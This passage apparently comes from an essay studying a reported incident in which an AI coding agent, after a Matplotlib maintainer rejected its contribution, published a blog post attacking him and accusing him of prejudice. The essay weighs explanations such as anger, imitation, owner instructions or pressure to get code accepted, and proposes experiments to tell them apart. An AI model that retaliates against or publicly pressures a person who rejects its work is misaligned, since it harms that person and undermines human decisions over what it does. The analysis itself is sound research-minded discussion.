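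The agent replied about half an hour later with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping", according to DeepakNess, a personal site that reproduces the exchange. The agent told him to "judge the code, not the coder" and accused him of prejudice. Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot’s Public Attack* reports that the post later disappeared and an apology followed, though it was unclear whether the agent or a person wrote it.

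It is also unclear whether the agent made the attack on its own. Willison (2026), who writes about software, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded by itself. In *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, Mossdorf says only that the bot had "apparently" published the post. The person who set the agent up could have told it to defend its work, or written the post themselves.

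Even if no person was involved, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have had a counterpart of anger that made it want to hurt Shambaugh for thwarting it. It may have been imitating the many indignant posts that programmers have published about maintainers who rejected their work. Or it may have been putting public pressure on Shambaugh to get its code accepted, which it could do without anger.

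### Telling anger from imitation

An experimenter could recreate the rejection many times on a private copy of the website and change one thing at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Change | Counterpart of anger | Imitation of angry posts | Owner's instructions | Pressure to accept the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any instruction to defend its work | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks stop | Attacks continue |
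| Make the rejection final, so that no pressure can reverse it | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
| Take away the blog, but let the agent give up something to harm the maintainer in a numbers-only game | It pays to harm him | It doesn't | It doesn't, unless the instructions cover this | It doesn't |

The third change is the most useful because a model has few angry blog posts about numbers-only games to copy. But a model that imitates people well enough will carry resentment from one setting to another, as people do. Imitation has then produced a functional counterpart of anger, and its origin in imitation makes no difference to the person the model tries to hurt.

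Researchers could also test whether the agent's reaction depends on blame. An angry agent should be less inclined to attack anyone if a faulty script, rather than a person, had closed the request. Anger also made Lerner's participants more optimistic about unrelated risks, so researchers could provoke a model and then ask it about the risk of floods or disease.

Finally, researchers could provoke the model naturally and then suppress its "angry" vector. If it retaliated less but remained as good at other tasks, that would be better evidence than adding anger from outside, because the anger would have come from the model's own response to the event. They should also suppress a vector for something unemotional, such as Peiris's example of perfectionism, to check that the effect is specific to anger. Researchers can't run any of these tests on the original incident without the model behind MJ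 Rathbun, but the agent's owner could still settle part of the question by publishing its instructions and a log of what it did in the half hour before the post appeared.
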